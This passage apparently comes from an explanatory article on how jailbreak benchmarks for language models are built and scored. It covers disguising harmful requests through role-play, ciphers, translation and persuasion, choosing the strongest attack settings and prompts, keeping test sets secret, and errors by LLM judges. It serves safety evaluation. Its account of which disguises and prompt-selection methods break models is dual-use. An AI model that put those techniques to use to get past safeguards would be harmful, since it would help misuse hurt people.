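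This is awkward for persuasion and role-play, because attackers often pretend to have an innocent purpose. A fraudster and an honest teacher could both say that the restaurant review is for a class on spotting fakes. Rejecting every variant with an innocent explanation would remove some of the most realistic disguises. A more useful test is whether a full answer would still serve the original aim. A ready-to-post review would, whatever the stated reason, but a list of signs that a review is fake would not. Testers can still disagree about cases in between, such as a deliberately clumsy review for the class to criticise.

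Encoding a request in a cipher preserves its aim, because decoding gives back the exact original, but a model that can't read the cipher can't tell what is being asked. SORRY-Bench includes worked examples in its encoded prompts to help models understand the task. Researchers could also encode some harmless requests in the same way and check whether the model can answer them. If it can't, its failure to answer the harmful ones is little evidence that it is safe.

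Variants that have become harmless can bias the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction, depending on the judge. Let $\ell$ be the share of these variants and $a$ the true success rate on the rest, and suppose the model answers all the harmless ones. A judge that compares answers with the seed request will mark those answers as failures and report $(1-\ell)a$. A judge that checks only whether the model complied with the variant will mark them as successes and report $(1-\ell)a + \ell$. With $\ell$ at 0.1 and $a$ at 0.2, the reported rates are 18% and 28% instead of 20%.

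### Checking that the aim survives

Similarity scores are the easiest check, but they miss many faults. *Single Canonical Prompts* compared the characters in each paraphrase with those in the original. The target score was between 0.30 and 0.88. Texts at 0.95 or above were flagged as near-copies, and those at 0.30 or below as possibly changed in meaning. This catches extreme cases, but adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning and few of its characters. The study therefore also had a language model compare each variant with its seed request.

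For most edits, *Specification-Based Testing* kept a variant only if it scored at least 0.85 against the original on a measure designed to reflect meaning. It also checked grammar and naturalness, and in two of the three topic areas it used a classifier to remove prompts not labeled harmful. The classifier removed only 13 of 1,849. Three researchers then read the 312 cases in which an edit had apparently turned a refusal into compliance. They confirmed only 19, because a case counted only if the variant had kept the original aim and the model had actually complied. The variants that had lost their aim had still passed every automatic check that applied to them. Meaning scores like this one are strongly affected by shared topics and vocabulary, and "write a fake review" has a lot in common with "report a fake review".

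Automatic scores can also reject good variants. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), one such score matched human reviewers' judgements on 60.7% of 438 rewrites, whereas labelling every rewrite harmful would have matched them on 81.3%.

When a language model checks the variants, its errors and missing verdicts affect which ones stay in the test set. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) made 3,355 prompts from 305 requests and had a model decide whether each prompt kept the original request's aim. The study excluded 270 prompts that the model rejected and 128 for which it gave no verdict. The rejected prompts included 24 English requests about copyright that were identical to the originals, so those verdicts must have been wrong. The test set also lost 14 of its 17 requests about chemical and biological harms, one of the most dangerous areas. Those 14 requests had 105 missing verdicts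 between them, possibly because the checking model avoided the subject.

The losses were this large partly because the study's main comparison included a request only if all nine of its versions had survived. Paired designs are prone to such losses. If each variant independently has a probability $q$ of being invalid, all $K$ variants of a request are valid with probability $(1-q)^K$. With 20 transformations and a 5% failure rate, only about 36% of requests would have a complete set.

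Kim and colleagues made the checker's task easier by showing GPT-4o each adapted prompt and asking which of the 22 original requests it contained. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time, so most prompts were still recognisable. But it could match even a weakened request for a fake review to the original if the other 21 requests concern unrelated crimes.

Test results can point to suspicious variants. *CleanScore* (2026) used them this way for ordinary mathematics and science tests, because a faulty rewrite should cause several models to fail on the same question. It looked for questions that at least two of five models answered correctly in their original form but got wrong in both rewrites. The science test had three such questions, against 0.7 expected by chance, but the rewrites of all three turned out to be sound. For jailbreaks, the equivalent warning sign would be a variant that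 even the most cautious models answer. Someone has to read that variant, because it may no longer ask for anything harmful, or it may hide the harmful request unusually well.

Human review is the most reliable of these checks, especially when reviewers have explicit criteria. *ROK-FORTRESS* used such criteria for the reverse task, turning disguised prompts into plain requests. Reviewers confirmed that each plain version kept the core harmful request, added nothing to it, made sense by itself and was in the right language. The rule against additions also matters for disguised variants, because a variant with extra requirements may be harder to fulfil than its seed request.

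The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. If three people spent one minute each on every SORRY-Bench variant, they would need 440 hours in total. Reading only the apparent successes takes much less time and removes the false ones, but faulty variants that the model refused stay in the total and lower the attack success rate.

When a variant is invalid, Maple and colleagues replace it with one from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the number of tests per category constant and avoids dropping the seed request. But if some requests are harder to transform than others, the attacks are tested on different sets of requests, so comparisons between individual attacks are no longer fully paired.

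## Selecting, hiding and replacing variants

Even after removing the faulty variants, testers usually have more than they can run. Many attacks have adjustable settings, and each setting gives a different variant of the same seed request. Eleven attacks with ten settings each would turn 264 seed requests into 29,040 variants, and testers would have to collect and judge every target model's answer to each one. Testers therefore keep only some of the variants, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how they choose them.

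Keeping only the variants that did best in a trial run raises the average success rate, whereas drawing variants at random changes it only by chance. For version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, applied every attack to every seed request, so no variant was dropped because it had failed. They still had to choose which attacks to include.

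### Keeping the settings that work best

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues listed the documented settings of each attack and compared them in a trial. They used about 15 seed requests, generally one per hazard category, and three models: Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. People and language models judged the answers. They put the settings with the highest success rates across the three models into the benchmark, but left out the seed requests.

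Leaving those requests out keeps lucky trial scores from inflating the attack's reported success rate. With one answer per prompt, 15 requests and three models give 45 answers for each setting. If an attack has ten settings that all really succeed 30% of the time, the best of them would score about 40% in the trial by luck alone. Testing on fresh requests brings the estimate back to about 30%. The trial is still too small to separate settings that perform similarly, so the benchmark may not contain the strongest ones.

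If the settings really differ, though, the winner will usually be stronger than most of the others, even on fresh requests. Using the winner suits a stress test, because a determined attacker can run the same kind of trial, and a model could look robust merely because the testers configured an attack badly. But someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum and never adjusts it will probably do worse, since an attack's best setting can far outperform its average one. The benchmark's ASR is therefore a poor estimate of how often a typical attempt succeeds.

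It is not a worst case either. The settings performed best on three particular models, but an attacker who cares about only one target would tune the attack on that target.

### Tested models that helped build the test

Suppose testers compare two settings on models A, B and C. The first setting succeeds 60% of the time on A and 20% on B and C, an average of 33%. The second succeeds 30% of the time on each model, so the testers keep the first. If the benchmark then includes A and a new model that behaves like B, A scores 60% and the new model 20%. Without A in the trial, the testers would have kept the second setting, and both models would have scored 30%.

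For this reason, Maple and colleagues also exclude models used to tune the settings, not just those that helped create attacks.

The rule failed for Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. The model helped write the prompts for one attack, and it was one of the three models in the settings trial. Maple and colleagues say that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade, but the trial also influenced the settings of the other ten attacks. If the trial raised Qwen's unsafe rate by five points on every attack, dropping one attack would not remove that increase from the others. To measure the whole effect, they would have to choose the settings again using only the other two models' answers and rerun Qwen on the new variants.

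For version 1.1, they plan to check candidate models against a recorded list before testing, comparing the underlying trained models rather than the names hosting services give them. Their description of the list mentions models that generate attacks or judge answers. The list would also need to include the models from the settings trial.

The trial and tested models also overlap by family. Four of the eight tested models (two Gemma, one Qwen and one DeepSeek) belong to families used in the trial. Two of these, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, so a shared family doesn't guarantee a large Resilience Gap. Size may matter more. Two of the three trial models were small, and the three smaller tested models had a mean gap of about 21 points. The overall mean of 7.57 implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Small models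 may be easier to break, but choosing settings largely on small models could also have widened the difference.

### Jailbreak Distillation

The MLCommons trial selected settings and then applied them to new requests. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, select individual prompts. They wanted a fixed test that any model could take, in place of attack programs that write different prompts for each target. Their procedure has five steps:

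1. Take 200 seed requests from HarmBench, the public set mentioned earlier.
2. Run existing attack programs on these requests against four small "development" models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B), and collect the resulting prompts in a pool.
3. Send the prompts to the development models and record which models each prompt breaks.
4. Select 500 prompts from the pool.
5. Run the same 500 on every model to be evaluated.

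They built one test from four single-prompt attacks and another from four multi-turn attacks, and compared three selection rules with a random draw. The results below are for the single-prompt test on ten evaluation models, none of which were among the four development models.

| Selection rule | Average ASR | Union coverage | Seed requests kept | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
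| Random draw | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% | 86.7% |
| Rank by success: take the prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Best per goal: go through the seed requests in turn, each time taking the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that request | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Combined: take the best prompt for each seed request, then fill up by rank | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% | 75.6% |

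Union coverage here is the share of the 200 seed requests for which at least one selected prompt succeeded, averaged over the models. Two models count as distinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals of their success rates don't overlap.

Ranking by success raised the ASR by almost 29 points over a random draw, while union coverage stayed at about 67%. The ten models were the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from the choice of prompts. Ranking dropped 45 of the 200 seed requests and replaced them with more variants of requests that were easier to get answered. A reader who saw only the two ASRs might think the ranked test had found dangerous behaviour on many more requests.

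The stronger set also separated fewer models, distinguishing 32 of the 45 possible pairs, against 39 for the random draw. One of the ten models, a version of Llama 3 with an extra built-in defence, had an ASR of only 7%, so the other nine must have averaged about 90%. When most prompts break most models, the models' scores cluster near the top. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI benchmarks, uses "saturation" for a similar condition, in which the leading models score near the ceiling and the test can no longer separate them statistically. Selecting for success can make a jailbreak test nearly saturated by the time it is released.

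Zhang and colleagues also ran the ranked set on 13 other models, including larger and newer relatives of the development models, unrelated families, reasoning models, and specialised medical and coding models. Every one had an ASR above 60%, and ten exceeded the development models' average. This is strong evidence that prompts selected on a few small models transfer to ordinary models of many kinds. But the 13 did not include the defended Llama 3, whose ASR of 7% suggests that the prompts may transfer poorly to a model with a defence that none of the development models had.

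### Whether a shared set makes comparison fair

Zhang and colleagues argue that giving every model the same prompts ensures a fair comparison. When an attack program writes new prompts for each model, it may spend more computing time on one than on another, and small changes in its configuration can change the result. A shared set removes both problems and lets other researchers repeat the test exactly.

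The set could still be harder for some models than for others if it is fitted to the development models. To check for this, the researchers rebuilt it without any Llama model in development, and then without Gemma. Leaving out Llama lowered the ASR of Llama 3.1 70B from 93.8% to 93.6% and that of the defended Llama 3 from 7.0% to 5.6%. Leaving out Gemma lowered the rates of two larger Gemma models by 1.6 points or less. These effects are small, but prompts strong enough to jailbreak nearly every model could hide a moderate bias.

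They also checked whether the models kept their order. For this they used Kendall's tau, which for ten models without ties is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2d}{45},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that change places. Leaving out one development family at a time gave values between 0.867 and 0.911, or two to three reversed pairs. A new set containing none of the original prompts gave 0.822, or four reversed pairs. The original set could not separate 13 of the 45 pairs with confidence, so a few reversals are unsurprising.

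These checks support the claim that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact prompts or on one development family. But every version of the set drew on the same attack programs, and a different collection of attacks might produce a different ranking.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models, and no choice of development models can fully prevent this. Suppose role-play works against model X 80% of the time, and unusual encodings work against model Y equally often. If the development models resemble X, selection will fill the test with role-play. The measured attack success rate may then be 80% for X and 10% for Y, even though an attacker who studied each model would do equally well against both. The comparison is fair in the sense that both models faced the same prompts, but it doesn't show which one is easier to break.

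Chao and colleagues similarly note that prompts developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against the same model with a defence added. In their tests, one attack succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-3.5, but when they reused its prompts against GPT-3.5 with a defence, only 5% worked. The defence may be that effective, or an attacker who knew about it might have written better prompts.

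A test can instead keep the attacker's goal fixed and measure how much effort each model takes to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This answers the question about X and Y more directly than a shared test set can, but the result depends on the skill and methods of the people or programs that attack the models.

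In the conversation version of Jailbreak Distillation, GPT-4o wrote some of the attack prompts and was also one of the models evaluated, which the MLCommons rule would forbid. The attacks weren't aimed at GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the overlap helped or hurt its score.

### Open sets and secret sets

Readers have to see a variant to check whether it still asks for the same thing as its seed request. Chao and colleagues therefore publish the prompts behind the results in JailbreakBench, along with the models' answers, the judge's verdicts and the settings of each attack. Researchers who submit a new attack supply the same material. In earlier studies, researchers often withheld their prompts, which made the results impossible to reproduce.

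One objection to publishing the prompts is that it helps people who want to misuse the models. Chao and colleagues reply that most of the attack programs are already public, that search engines can find most of the information the prompts seek, and that developers can make models safer by training them on the prompts. They also shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publication.

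Training on published variants makes them less useful as a test. If a developer trains a model to refuse 500 of them, the model's ASR on those variants will fall even if it has only learned to refuse familiar disguises. JailbreakBench reports a possible example. The most popular template from a public jailbreak website succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so well known. If so, the 0% is good evidence about that template, but very weak evidence that the models would refuse others.

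Maple and colleagues use the same concern to argue for secrecy. They add that developers can tune a model to satisfy a public judge, and they cite BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. There is similar evidence from outside jailbreaking. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the US government's testing centre CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro competitive on the capability benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but weaker on a set that CAISI had held back. This gap could come from training on the public tests or from a developer's tendency to report the tests on which its model does well.

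For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues published neither the attacks nor the names of the papers that described them, but they privately described the attacks to the owners of the tested systems. Security researchers disclose software flaws in the same way, so that the owner can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. The practice is more complicated for a benchmark, because the owner of a tested model also has the most to gain from training on the test. Version 1.0 is stricter, in that developers should learn in general terms how a model failed while the prompts stay protected.

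The rules for version 1.0 divide the material as follows:

- MLCommons publishes the methods, the classification of attacks, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates, and each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap. It gives results by hazard and by attack category only as averages over all the models.
- It withholds the identities of the attacks, their settings and code, the finished prompts, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It also withholds each model's results by hazard and by attack category.
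- Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions.

Maple and colleagues made these decisions by considering the worst realistic harm from each item, because nobody can take back a published result. They withheld each model's results on child sexual exploitation partly for accuracy. They had agreed to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, and could not yet calculate margins that included the judge's mistakes. Child-safety experts told them the results would be useful to organisations working against such exploitation, and Maple and colleagues expect to publish them in later releases.

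Readers have to take a secret test largely on trust, because they cannot see whether the variants kept the original request's aim or whether the testers implemented a strong attack badly. Independent audits can make up for this if the auditors see enough of the test. So far, one of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed the attack code, which is a useful check for mistakes but not an outside audit.

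Keeping the prompts secret also limits which models testers can include, because sending a prompt to a company's online service gives the company a copy. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, so version 1.0 has no results for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

MLCommons' general safety benchmark, AILuminate, uses both public and hidden prompts. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* page, the public practice prompts provide transparency and help developers improve their systems, while the hidden prompts discourage fitting a system to the test. Developers can also take an online practice test, which, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, uses the private judge and a random selection of about half the full prompt set, and closely approximates the official result. This could weaken the protection that hidden prompts provide,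 because a developer who tries 20 versions of a model on the practice test and releases the best-scoring one has partly fitted it to the test, even without reading any of the prompts.

### Renewing the set

Test designers can replace the variants regularly instead of trying to keep a test secret for years. Zhang and colleagues propose this as the main use of their method. To add a new development model, designers run all the attacks on it, put the resulting prompts in the pool and select again. To add a new attack, they run it on all the development models. They can also rerun the same attacks with different random choices. They can then leave each published set open to inspection, because a new set will replace it before training on the old one matters much.

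This takes little human effort but can require a lot of computing. One of their attacks first builds a library of strategies, and even a shortened version of the original procedure would have taken more than seven days on an A100, a processor commonly used for AI. They stopped earlier, after finding that the attack had largely stopped producing new strategies. Renewal also protects only against training on particular prompts. If developers train a model on the output of the same public attack programs, it will already have been trained on prompts similar to the fresh ones, even if the wording is new.

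The larger problem is comparing results over time. Zhang and colleagues found that as they added development models and attacks, the selected prompts succeeded more often. A renewed set will therefore tend to be harder than the old one. If a company's 2025 model scores 60% on the old set and its 2026 model scores 60% on the new one, the newer model may well be safer.

Two releases of a benchmark can reveal little about progress when the test changes between them. MLCommons' average Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, seed requests, attacks and judge all changed. Version 1.1 will have new seed requests, more attacks and a new judge, so its figure will not be directly comparable with 7.57 either.

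Testers can partly correct for this by running the old and new sets on the same unchanged models. If those models score 40% on the old set and 55% on the new one under the same judge, the 15-point difference comes from the change of prompts. The correction is only approximate for other models, because the new attacks may be harder for some models to resist than for others. The old models must also still be available. Two of the ten models selected for version 1.0 became unavailable before the tests were complete because the hosting service changed which models it offered.

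## Judging answers to disguised requests

Disguising a request often changes the form of the answer too. A model that complies may put the fake restaurant review in a conversation between two characters, or write it in Tamil or Morse code. A model that misinterprets the prompt may produce a story with no review in it, or nonsense. The judge, usually a language model itself, has to tell these apart. It makes more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others, so two disguises that work equally often can get different measured attack success rates (ASRs).

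*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges and found that changing an answer's style could make them miss more unsafe answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put harmful Chinese requests through 21 transformations and ran seven judges on the answers of four models. Two of the transformations used acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. All seven judges recognised a smaller share of the unsafe answers to these requests. Most of the reference labels came from agreement among models, and three experts checked only samples, so labelling errors could explain part of the drop.

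### How judging errors enter the rate

Let $\alpha$ again be the true success rate of an attack. The judge recognises some share of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and these add $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ to the reported rate. The remaining $1-\alpha$ of the answers are failures. The judge wrongly counts some share of them as successes, called the false positive rate (FPR), which adds $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$. For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues therefore write the expected ASR as

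$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

They give an example in which a judge scores two models that are equally easy to break, and is equally accurate on both. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) below can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
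| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe only because the judge flags its answers more readily. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on each model would not reveal this.

Real judges differ in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

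The formula also applies to the Resilience Gap. If the judge has the same error rates on plain and disguised requests, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, so errors make it look smaller. If the error rates differ, the judge's errors can produce a gap where none exists. For example, if a model never gives an unsafe answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers to plain requests and 12% of its answers to disguised ones because they are stranger, the testers will report a gap of 10 percentage points.

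### Three judges, eight attacks

In a study published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with the same 50 requests each time. They judged the answers in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers gives each answer a risk score. A score above 0.5 is a success.
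- A larger model, Qwen3 30B, follows the written criteria of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. It gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are. Under the published scoring rule, the two ratings must add up to at least 7 for a success.

These are the average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks, and for all eight together:

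| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Automated rephrasing with feedback | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that a separate scoring model had picked for the classifier, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. When asked for a letter of false accusations to someone's employer, for example, the model returned a garbled version of the request, probably because it took translation to be the task. An answer like this contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier counted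 40 of the 50 answers as successes, although only 19 did anything beyond translating the request, so at least 21 of the 40 were false alarms.

However, the classifier was stricter than Qwen3 on the fictional scenario, where it found no successes and Qwen3 found 56 out of 150. Correcting every rate by the same amount would therefore not make the two judges agree.

The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks, but it doesn't establish the true ranking. Nguyen and colleagues had no formal human labels, and nobody has checked how accurate Qwen3 is with these criteria. Qwen3 also helped build two of the attacks, including the persuasion attack that it then ranked first. All three target models are small, two date from 2023, and 50 requests is a small sample. For attacks that produced several answers, the judges used different rules for choosing which one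 counted, so the table compares whole judging procedures.

Judges disagree partly about what counts as a success. Xie and colleagues told their human reviewers to look for substantial content that directly resolves the original request, and to count everything else, including nonsense, as a refusal. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation as unsafe if the translated text is itself harmful. That makes sense for a hateful speech, because the text itself does the harm, but translating a request for a hateful speech doesn't produce the speech. Testers need written rules for such cases before they can say a judge has made an error.

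### What people find when they check

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The answers came from four models, under plain requests and four kinds of attack. The human reviewers agreed that the answer was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages and prints 78% beside this count.) The reviewers counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked, so they were not especially strict.

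The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of attack and model. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy varied with the combination. On plain requests, one judge correctly classified as few as 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

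The near-chance accuracy applies to the doubtful answers left after the first judge removed those it considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which are the easiest to classify. It doesn't mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, people reviewed 185 answers, and both automatic judges likewise agreed with them more often about refusal than about unsafe compliance.

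False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts and stop when the judge reports a success, because every attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each attempt would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts per request, even if none had worked. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations had the highest reported ASR. When they multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed, the same attack had the lowest. This correction accounts for false alarms but not for missed successes, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed as safe.

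Using several judges is only a partial remedy. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### The MLCommons judge

For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues split the judgement into steps. A group of models first checks for a refusal and decodes the answer if necessary. The models then rate the answer from 0 to 2 on how much practical help it gives and, for most hazards, on how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. An answer that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

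Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels for 859 answers from 15 seed requests, ten attacks and 12 models. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had chosen to keep misses low, which tends to produce more false alarms, and they say both figures are above their target. The judge also couldn't judge answers to the one attack that the published rates leave out.

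The human labels also have weaknesses. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a reliability scale), but less well on the two ratings it was based on (0.54 and 0.63). One person labelled the other 819. The labelled set has no answers to two attacks that were added to the benchmark later.

The two error rates can't describe the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the expected ASR would be

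$$0.836\,\alpha + 0.379\,(1-\alpha) = 0.379 + 0.457\,\alpha,$$

which is at least 37.9% even if no answer is unsafe. But the judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to disguised requests and 11.08% of those to plain ones. Even the category of attacks with the highest rate reached only 35.7%. The reported rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so unless the judge missed most of the unsafe answers, it must have flagged fewer than 18.65% of the safe answers to disguised requests.

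The most likely explanation is that the 859 answers were harder to judge than the benchmark's answers. Suppose the judge never flags a clear refusal but flags 60% of other safe answers. If 63% of the safe answers in the labelled set are not clear refusals, the FPR there is about 38%. If the share in the benchmark is 20%, the same judge has an FPR of 12%. The actual proportions are unknown, but any difference in attacks, models or requests could have this effect.

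This also rules out the usual correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the error formula for the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With the MLCommons figures for disguised requests, the result is $(0.1865 - 0.379)/0.457$, or about −42%, which is impossible. If the observed rate had been 45%, the formula would have given a plausible 16%, and the testers would have had no sign that they were using the wrong error rates.

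Maple and colleagues argue that the judge is stable enough for relative grades, which depend on a model's unsafe rate divided by that of a reference model. They expect the division to cancel some of the error that all models share, but warn that errors may still differ between models and attacks. Even identical error rates can distort the ratio. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 4% and the reference model's is 1%, and the judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags 10% of the safe ones. The reported rates are then 13.6% and 10.9%, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.25. On the MLCommons scale, this changes the grade from "Poor" to "Good".

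### Decoding and translating answers

Testers often convert answers in a cipher or another language to plain English before judging them, which can introduce errors. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reverses each cipher exactly and uses a small translation model for the five languages. However, it translates only the first 3,000 characters of an answer, so the translation can omit harmful material that comes later.

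It also decodes every answer to an encoded request, as Xie and colleagues do, even when the answer isn't in the cipher. If the model replies with harmful instructions in ordinary English, decoding turns them into gibberish, and the judge records a failed jailbreak. A low score on encoded requests can therefore undercount successful jailbreaks.

The MLCommons judge first checks whether an answer needs decoding, then scores the meaning a user could extract from it. This is better, but the check can fail. According to Maple and colleagues, one possible reason some models appeared safer under disguise is that the judge couldn't decode or understand their answers. Testers could also judge both the raw and the decoded text and count the answer as unsafe if either version is unsafe. That would catch the plain-English reply, but it would also give the judge two chances to raise a false alarm.

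### Asking the judge again

A judge that runs at a temperature above zero can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit studied this in *The Great Pretender* (May 2026) with four attacks, five target models and two judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time they asked. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, depending on the attack, model and judge. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. Asking again made no difference when the judge's temperature was zero.

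The largest reported effect is a drop of 54 percentage points. When ten harmful verdicts were required, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate (ASR) from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes this as inflation of the ASR from relying on a single verdict. The size of the experiment is unclear, since the main text mentions ten prompts and the appendix 1,000. If it was ten, with five runs of each attack, small differences could easily be due to chance.

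Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success. The drop in measured success when verdicts must be unanimous doesn't establish this alone, because requiring unanimity also discards real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, all ten verdicts on that answer will be correct only about 35% of the time. A majority vote would reduce random variation while discarding far fewer real successes.

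No voting rule helps when the judge consistently misclassifies an answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more repeatable but not necessarily correct, and it doesn't guarantee identical output from a commercial service. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

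### Checking the judge for each transformation and model

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and each jailbreak method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows, using ordinary exam questions, that correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another can seriously distort them. In biology, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the harder of the two subjects Fiedler studied, sharing error rates between the models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

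Testers can avoid borrowed error rates by labelling answers from the benchmark run itself. For each transformation and model, they draw one random sample of answers that the judge flagged and another of answers that it passed. Let $A$ be the share of all answers that the judge flagged, $v$ the share of flagged answers that people find unsafe, and $m$ the share of passed answers that people find unsafe. The corrected success rate is

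$$\hat{\alpha} = A\,v + (1-A)\,m.$$

If the judge flags 18.65% of answers, and human reviewers find that 60% of the flagged answers and 2% of the rest are unsafe, the corrected rate is about 12.8%. This estimate can't be negative, and it includes successful attacks that the judge missed. But it depends on the human labels being right, so at least two people should label each answer independently and resolve their disagreements.

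The main obstacle is the amount of labelling. The 859 MLCommons labels covered ten attacks and 12 models, an average of about seven per combination. Collecting 100 labels for each combination of the 11 attacks and eight models in the published results would take 8,800. Spreading 1,100 labels evenly across these combinations would give 100 per attack and about 137 per model, because each label counts towards both. That is enough to find a judge that consistently does badly on one disguise or one model, but it could miss an error confined to one pairing, the kind Schwinn and colleagues found. A sensible compromise is to start with the even spread and add labels for any pairing whose reported rate is surprising or would decide a comparison.

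## What a family of variants shows about a model

A model might refuse to write the fake restaurant review when asked directly, but write it as part of a scene between two characters. The underlying request is the same in both prompts, so the role-play is the most likely reason for the different responses.

One pair of answers is still weak evidence, because the model's answers vary between runs and the judge makes errors. To confirm a change on a single request, testers would have to send both prompts several times. Over hundreds of requests, random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out, so a difference between the average rates is much stronger evidence.

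A family of variants also helps locate the weakness. If role-play, translation and misspellings all succeed, the model's refusals probably depend heavily on the exact wording of a request. If only role-play succeeds, developers can focus on how the model handles role-play.

### What the Resilience Gap counts

In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, Maple and colleagues found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. This is a net figure. Let $g$ be the share of tests in which the model answers the plain request safely and the variant unsafely, and let $r$ be the share in which the reverse happens. Then

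$$\text{Resilience Gap} = g - r.$$

Since $r$ can't exceed the baseline rate, $g$ must be between 7.57% and 18.65% for the benchmark as a whole. The averages alone don't narrow that range.

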